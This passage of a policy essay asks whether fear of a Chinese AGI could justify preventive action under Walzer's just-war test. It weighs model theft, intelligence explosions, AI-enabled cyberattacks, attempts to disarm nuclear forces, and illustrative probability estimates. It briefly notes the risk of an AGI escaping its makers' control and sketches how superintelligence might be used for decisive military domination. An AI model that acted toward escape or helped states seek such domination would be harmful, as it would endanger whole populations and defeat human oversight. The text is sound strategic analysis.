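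What Bessent described would not slow either country's progress towards AGI. It concerns how armed forces use AI, and he mentioned no inspections. An incident channel is still useful because it lets each government ask what the other is doing before assuming the worst. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, argues that a shared fear of disaster may be enough to bring rivals into talks even if formal regulation proves impossible. He may be too hopeful about how much that fear can achieve. But Walzer forbids extreme measures while an alternative has a reasonable chance of working. The two governments have just started talking and expect their leaders to meet again in December, so they do not yet know whether talks will work.

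### A rival that comes second

If the forecasts are right and the lag holds, China will get AGI some months after the United States, which will have had that time to use its own AGI for defence. China's AGI would still be close in time, but people who speak of losing the race usually fear that China alone will have AGI. A lead of months may or may not be decisive, but if it is, the United States would have that advantage.

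The Chinese programme would be the danger the argument needs only if something else happened, such as China overtaking the United States. That could happen because American companies slow down, because a Chinese laboratory finds a better method, or because the United States wastes its lead. By the rough figures above, the chance of this is between one in eight and a little over one in four, which is a good reason to watch Chinese progress closely. However, the date of AGI is not evidence that the two countries will change places.

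Stealing an American model would be a quicker way for China to catch up. A model is a very large file, and a spy who copied it would close the gap in a day. Forecasts for American companies would then apply to China too, since China would have AGI soon after there was one to steal. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. I think theft is the most plausible way for short American timelines to lead to a Chinese AGI soon.

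Still, stealing a model would at best make China equal to the United States, which would keep its own copy. With fewer chips, China could also run fewer copies. The obvious remedy is to guard the model better, which harms nobody. If a government protected its best models badly and then declared an emergency because China might steal them, it would lack alternatives because it had not prepared any. Bellamy makes the same criticism of Britain's air planners.

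China might also do great harm without leading in AI. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI could favour attackers over defenders, for instance by helping states or private groups invent biological weapons. If so, a country with better AI than China's might still be unable to defend itself against a Chinese attack.

This is a serious worry, but the harm differs from the one people fear in losing a race, which is permanent domination and requires a lead. A country that could kill millions but not disarm its victim would be in roughly the position of a nuclear power, and states have lived with such neighbours for decades by threatening to retaliate. Open models make the problem harder because anyone can download them, but for the same reason the problem is less specific to China's government. When Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, he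 was describing tools that a criminal anywhere could be using.

As for the risk that an AGI escapes its makers' control, the American one would carry it first.

### What would count as a threat under way?

Walzer's test for striking first requires manifest intent and active preparation. He wrote it for armies on borders, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

Training a large model or subsidising chip factories would not meet the imminence condition, since a country would do either to make its economy richer. Stealing an American model would be hostile, but states often spy on each other without treating it as the start of a war. The threat would look much more serious if the Chinese government took over the leading companies, stopped them publishing, moved most of the country's chips to one secret project under military command, and began building the weapons that the project designed.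 Even then, the United States would need some sign of what the weapons were for, such as a demand that Taiwan surrender.

Nothing in Xi's speeches or in the talks resembles this. The test is also uncomfortable to apply to the United States. Greminger quotes Trump as saying in July that America's goal "must be to dominate the future", and that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period". At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the United States the world leader. His government is restricting China's access to chips while American companies race ahead. A Chinese official could find better quotations than an American one to argue that a threat was under way.

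That official would still be wrong to call it an attack. Politicians boast, wanting to dominate an industry is different from wanting to injure anyone, and refusing to sell chips is not an act of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government single-mindedly racing would not do. Americans who find these replies convincing should accept similar ones from China.

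### Would an American race speed China up?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then looks better whether the other country holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0).

This reasoning treats the other country's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country can influence whether its opponent races. The table shows how much influence it would need. Suppose China would race with a probability of 90 per cent if America raced, but 20 per cent if America held back. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 to the United States, and holding back is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the 20 per cent rises to 30, holding back is worth 2.1, which is less than racing.

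On these payoffs, holding back is better only if America's choice makes a very large difference to China's. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs means much, and they think a race between the two countries would be far more dangerous than its supporters admit. If both racing is worth 1 rather than 2, the order stays the same, but the value of racing falls to 1.3. Holding back would then be better even if there were a 50% chance that China raced anyway.

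It is hard to say how much influence the United States has over China's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the American claim that a race is under way becomes widely accepted. An American programme would also give Chinese companies more to copy and Chinese spies more to steal. Chip controls slow Chinese companies for now, but they also give China a reason to build a chip industry that American rules could not reach. Bessent's account of the missing H200 orders suggests that China is trying to build one.

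Supporters of racing can answer that China would pursue the most powerful AI anyway, for the same economic reasons as everyone else, so holding back would only give away the lead. This may be true, since Chinese companies have been ambitious enough to get within months of the frontier. But supporters would have to show that China would go just as fast without an American race, and the public evidence mildly suggests otherwise. If China would go slower, the United States would be helping to create the danger it cites to excuse racing. Walzer rejected a similar argument when Americans used it to justify bombing Hiroshima.

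## From a rival's AGI to its use against others

A rival that has just trained an AGI has a model and the computers to run it, which do no harm by themselves. To endanger another country, the rival would have to turn them into a weapon, a way of breaking into foreign networks, or a threat that other governments believe. Forecasts of AGI do not cover the interval to use, which is the time from when a rival first has AGI to when it is able and willing to use it to coerce or attack others.

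Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, expect AI's most important military effects only after a long delay, which could last until around the 2050s. Their subjects partly differ, since Aschenbrenner has superintelligence in mind, while Ding and Dafoe describe how armies gradually adopt AI of every kind.

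### Using AI to build better AI

A rival would probably use its AGI for AI research first, since most of what people fear would come from superintelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers how this might compress years of progress into months or less. Software improvements are the most likely route, because a company can use a better system for research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The evidence that software improvements alone could compress progress this much is still preliminary.

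In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that such a process must eventually level off, but they think it could go very far first. They roughly estimate that language models use about 100,000 times as much computation as people do to learn the same amount. If AI researchers could remove much of that inefficiency, a country could make large gains without waiting for new chips.

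How long this takes depends on the length of each round, in which one AI system builds a better successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes *A*ₙ for a system's ability after *n* rounds and *T*ₙ for the time the *n*th round takes. *A*ₙ is finite for every *n*, however large the gain from each round, so ability can grow without limit within a fixed period only if the rounds keep getting shorter.

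If the first round takes six months and every later round takes as long, four rounds take two years. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, four rounds take a little over eleven months, and all later rounds together add less than another month. Ord warns that many kinds of round could take months or years. A developer has to train and test each new model, and its supply of chips limits how many experiments it can run at once, so the rounds might not keep shrinking for long.

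Foreign governments would see very little of this. METR had to work inside Anthropic to estimate the company's speed-up, and a rival is unlikely to give outsiders that access. Satellites can show a data centre's size, but Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside signals alone could show whether its computers are doing civilian or military work.

### From a design to a weapon

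Aschenbrenner's main evidence that better technology wins wars is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

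The gap between American and Chinese models seems to be four to eight months. At ten years of progress a year, a rival with a lead of that size would be only about three to seven years ahead in weapons, while a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 or 30 years of technology. A lead of months would be enough only if progress were much faster, or if a weapon could win without so large a lead. Aschenbrenner suggests both. He says that in a rapid intelligence explosion, AI could go from roughly human level to far above it in a few months. He calls this plausible but not certain.

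The coalition also had its stealth aircraft and guided bombs before the war started. A state that has only designs still has to make the weapons and teach its forces to use them. Fearon's example is an AGI with brilliant ideas about drone swarms. Somebody would have to build factories and make thousands of small decisions about how to produce the drones and how the armed forces should operate them. People in different parts of these organisations want different things and know different things, and Fearon thinks there are hard limits on how well even a very clever planner could reconcile them.

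Ding and Dafoe expect a long delay because they think AI resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb. AI and electricity are both general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses, and have their full effect only after people have changed other things to suit them. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s, after factories had changed their layouts. The US Navy could have used radio as early as 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board ship.

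An early start did not guarantee a lasting military advantage either. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans, who had access to Russian marching orders, captured 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's weak electrical industry. That explanation is less reassuring about China because, according to Aschenbrenner, China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

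There are good reasons to think AGI would become dangerous before the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe count from the early 2010s, so by the time an AGI was built in 2028, armies would have been adapting to AI for more than fifteen years. Unlike electricity, AGI could also do some of the adapting itself, by redesigning factories or writing the software that connects new weapons to old ones. And a rival might not need to transform its whole army if one new weapon was good enough. Ding and Dafoe's comparison supports this, since submarines, a much narrower technology than electricity, spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them.

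Even so, that took thirteen years. For a new weapon that a country must mass-produce, a few years seems a more reasonable guess than a few months or a few decades, though there is little evidence for any figure. Ding and Dafoe admit that they studied only one case and that AI differs from electricity in important ways.

Other countries would have a better chance of noticing this stage than of noticing the research, because factories are large, weapons need testing, and troops have to practise with them. Small weapons are easier to hide, as Ukraine showed when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there.

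### Attacks that need no factory

The case for a short interval is strongest for cyber operations. A state can copy a hacking tool as soon as its AI has written it, and needs no production line. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking might shut down the armed forces of countries without superintelligence before its owner had deployed it widely, though he doesn't explain how. The victim might have no warning, and might not even recognise the attack, because sabotage is hard to tell from an ordinary fault.

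Fearon thinks the damage would mostly be temporary. If hackers disabled a country's military communications, its engineers would start restoring them, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly by bombing the country or overthrowing its government. Hackers might also damage weapons, which could take longer to repair. Fearon adds that if both sides could break into each other's systems, neither could be sure its own would work, which might make both less willing to start a war.

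Fearon is less confident about a one-sided advantage. A state whose AI could find every intruder in its own systems and disable the other side's command systems might gain a great deal on the battlefield, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic. If it is, an attacker could combine new hacking tools with the ships, aircraft and missiles it already has, and the time between its getting AGI and using it against others might be weeks or months. China already has missiles that threaten American forces in the western Pacific, so Taiwan would be in danger from this combination much sooner than the American mainland.

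Biological weapons might also take little industry to make, but a state that attacked a nuclear power with them, or with hackers and conventional forces, would still have to fear retaliation.

### Getting past nuclear weapons

A rival could not safely dominate a nuclear power unless it could stop that power from retaliating. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The superintelligence must improve military power in a sudden leap, because others could keep up with gradual gains, and it must be able to undermine nuclear deterrents.

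Aschenbrenner thinks it probably could. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones might slip into a country and sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. Factories would have to produce all of this hardware, so this route to domination would probably take years.

In Fearon's view, an attacker would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. It would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could make this harder by using decoys and by isolating its command systems more thoroughly from other networks. If the oceans became transparent, the defender could move its missile submarines into a lake such as Lake Superior. If missile defences became nearly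 perfect, it could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula that shows why an attacker's confidence matters so much. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking is worthwhile only if the attacker values success at more than

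*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With invented values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, an attacker that is 90 per cent sure of success must value success at more than about 12. If it is 99 per cent sure, the threshold falls to about 2. The attacker therefore needs to know whether its chance of failure is one in ten or one in a hundred, which is hard to find out for an operation that nobody has tried.

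The same paper claims that none of this would apply to AGI, because the first country to get it would dominate all others absolutely and nobody could strike back. But the paper's model assumes this, so the model is not evidence against Fearon, who disputes that assumption.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises a better objection to Fearon. It warns that if AI let a rival find new weaknesses every few months, the repairs might come too late, because countries change their nuclear forces very slowly. The United States, for example, began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. This is a real difficulty for Fearon, but some of his countermeasures, such as decoys, do not require a new submarine. The attacker would also face delays in building sensors and interceptors, and it would have to find nearly every warhead, because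 the defender needs only a few to survive.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is a fair reason not to feel certain that deterrence will hold, but it does not show that the danger is close. A large and varied nuclear force like America's seems likely to keep deterring a rival for years after the rival gets AGI. A small force would be at greater risk.

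### When a lead becomes decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of a country's lead in AI may matter more for gaining a decisive advantage than reaching a particular level, which people often assume is enough. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also see several reasons why it could be hard to get far enough ahead to dominate.

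Catching up with the best models may be easier than improving on them, since a follower can train its own model on the leader's answers. A follower can also steal the leader's model. Observers usually put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most determined efforts of a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think companies could reach level four or five within a few months. Aschenbrenner uses the same weakness to argue that China could easily steal American secrets. But if China led in AI, the United States could presumably steal from it too, unless China guarded its models much better.

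These efforts to catch up might fail if there is an intelligence explosion. If each generation of AI finds better ways of training the next, a leader could pull away even from a follower that copied last month's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question whose answer depends partly on whether the gains shrink with each generation.

The lead also has to last long enough to be useful. Suppose a rival reaches AGI eight months before anyone else and needs two years to build weapons that can win a war. Its competitors would then have AGI for sixteen months before the weapons were ready, and could use it to design defences. Developing a cyberattack might take only weeks, so an eight-month lead could be ample. Aschenbrenner's claim about mere months is therefore much more plausible for a cyberattack than for drones and missile defences. But an advantage in hacking alone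 would probably not be enough to conquer a nuclear power.

### Would the rival use its advantage?

Even a state that could dominate others might choose not to. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They write about America rather than China and do not predict what a state with a decisive lead would do, but the problems they describe would arise for any country with such a lead.

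A state's behaviour today may reveal little about what it would do with far more power and far fewer constraints. Its aims can also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people who have it. Its promises would be hard to believe too. Ordinarily a state that breaks its word damages its reputation, but the gains from domination could be so large that an aggressive government would gladly accept that damage. It might behave well until it had its advantage and then attack.

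If this is right, Xi's speeches about sharing AI are weak evidence that China would hold back. China's conduct so far is not conclusive evidence of the opposite. Aschenbrenner points to the camps where China has held Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats against Taiwan, but he admits that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions. The threats against Taiwan are the most relevant because they concern people outside China's control, but they do not show that China would try to subjugate the United States.

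Patell and Guest see some hope for restraint. Other governments might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state would gain one, or that it would want to use it, so partial reassurance could be enough to keep the peace. The leading state could also make it harder for itself to violate other states' sovereignty, for instance by writing respect for that sovereignty into the documents that govern how its AI systems behave.

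They add that rivals might expect the advantage to be temporary. This would make a rival's lead less frightening to other countries, but it would also give an aggressive leader a reason to use the advantage before it disappeared. A leader can resist that temptation, though. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had an atomic monopoly.

No powerful state can prove how its future leaders will behave, so a rival's difficulty in making a credible promise should not count as evidence of hostile intent.

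A critic could reply that a state with a decisive lead would not need to attack, because others would obey it out of fear. On this view, a country loses some of its freedom as soon as a rival can overwhelm it.

Weaker countries do defer to stronger ones without being threatened, and a government that knew it had no defence would be very careful about whom it offended. But Fearon notes that America's huge superiority over North Korea has given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim government give up its nuclear weapons. Superior power coerces a weaker state only if that state believes the stronger one can act and might do so. A rival that wanted to frighten others with a secret hacking tool would have to reveal something about what the tool could do, which might help them block it.

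Fear also doesn't produce every harm at once. A government that softens its criticism of a powerful neighbour has lost something, but its people are not yet enslaved. The horror Walzer requires would begin when the rival started to impose its will on things that people cannot give up, which would require making demands. If no country could resist by then, the demands would come too late to serve as a warning. So the objection is strongest when the victim has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has them.

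### Multiplying the chances

A cautious observer might put the chance that a rival uses AGI against others within two years at 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 per cent. An alarmed observer might put it at 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 22 per cent. The first factor in each calculation is the chance of AGI within two years, taken from the earlier rough results for medians six years and two years away respectively. The other factors are invented. Each factor assumes that the events before it have happened. The last two columns show how one observer's total changes if that observer adopts the other's figure on a single point.

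| Event | Cautious | Alarmed | Cautious total after the change | Alarmed total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI within two years | 0.21 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| The rival has it too, or has it first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7% | 12.3% |
| The rival's lead is decisive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| The rival uses it against others in that time | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.2% | 9.5% |

The alarmed observer's total is about 23 times the cautious observer's, but no single disagreement accounts for more than a factor of about 2.4. If the two agreed on when AGI would arrive, their totals would still differ almost tenfold.

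The cautious observer's probability for the date has the most room to rise, but raising it alone would have little effect. Even if AGI were certain to arrive within two years, the total would be only 4.5 per cent. If the lead and its use were both certain, the total would be 10.5 per cent, so evidence about those two together would matter more. An observer who feels safe because AGI seems far off should therefore also check the assumptions about the lead and its use.

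The weakest part of the alarmed observer's estimate is the assumption about a decisive lead. The figures 0.9 and 0.7 together imply a 63 per cent chance that the rival has both AGI and a decisive lead, but by the rough estimate in the previous section, China has only about a 12 to 28 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. Replacing 63 per cent with that range lowers the observer's total to between 4 and 10 per cent, even if we assume that reaching AGI first always gives a decisive lead.

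The alarmed observer could answer that China might reach AGI second and still overtake the United States by building robots and power stations faster. That is possible, and Ding and Dafoe's emphasis on industry gives it some support. But overtaking the United States would take time, and these calculations cover only two years.

The last figure in each product also combines whether the rival would want to attack with whether it would be ready in time. If the rival needs at least a year after AGI to prepare, only an AGI built in the first of the two years could do harm within that period. If the chance of AGI is the same in each year, the alarmed observer's 50 per cent then falls to 29 per cent and the whole product to about 13 per cent. If preparation takes two years or more, the chance of harm within the two years is zero, whatever the rival wants.

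### Is there time for other means?

Whether Walzer's condition about other means is met depends partly on how long a rival's AGI would take to become a usable weapon. If it took several years, other countries would have those years, as well as the time before AGI, to build their own AGI, copy the rival's model, protect their nuclear forces, or negotiate.

On the last-chance reading, the deadline might come earlier if the rival's lead grows too fast for anyone to catch up. But while the rival is still building factories and looking for submarines, its victims can retaliate, so they have not yet lost their last means of protection.

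Defence is the least doubtful of the alternatives, because governments can start on it without anyone else's consent. They can separate nuclear command systems from outside networks, maintain backup communications, and keep paper tables of codes. These steps harm nobody and are most useful against hacking, where the interval is likely to be shortest.

Agreement is slower and less certain. Katzke and Futerman think states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They also think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, because it would be separate from the rest of the economy. The leading AI projects of 2026 aren't separate in this way, since they belong to companies that sell their models to the public. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more doubtful about inspection, because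 civilian and military AI are often the same and inspectors would learn each country's secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable through markings or separate hardware.

Brundage notes that past arms agreements with inspections took years of research and negotiation. If AGI is two years away and hacking tools follow within weeks, there may not be enough time for a full treaty. Aschenbrenner thinks hopes for a safety treaty are fanciful because each side would be too tempted to cheat. Yet he also wants the United States, once it is clearly going to win, to offer China a deal that includes a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. So he objects to negotiating during a close race. Even then, a less ambitious agreement might be possible, such as a promise to keep AI away from nuclear command systems.

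The interval probably leaves time for other means against a rival that has to manufacture its weapons or disarm a large nuclear power. It may be too short for a country to begin preparing against a cyberattack backed by existing forces, especially if that country is small and close to the rival. Preparations for that case have to be made before AGI arrives, and governments can make them now even if the short forecasts are right.
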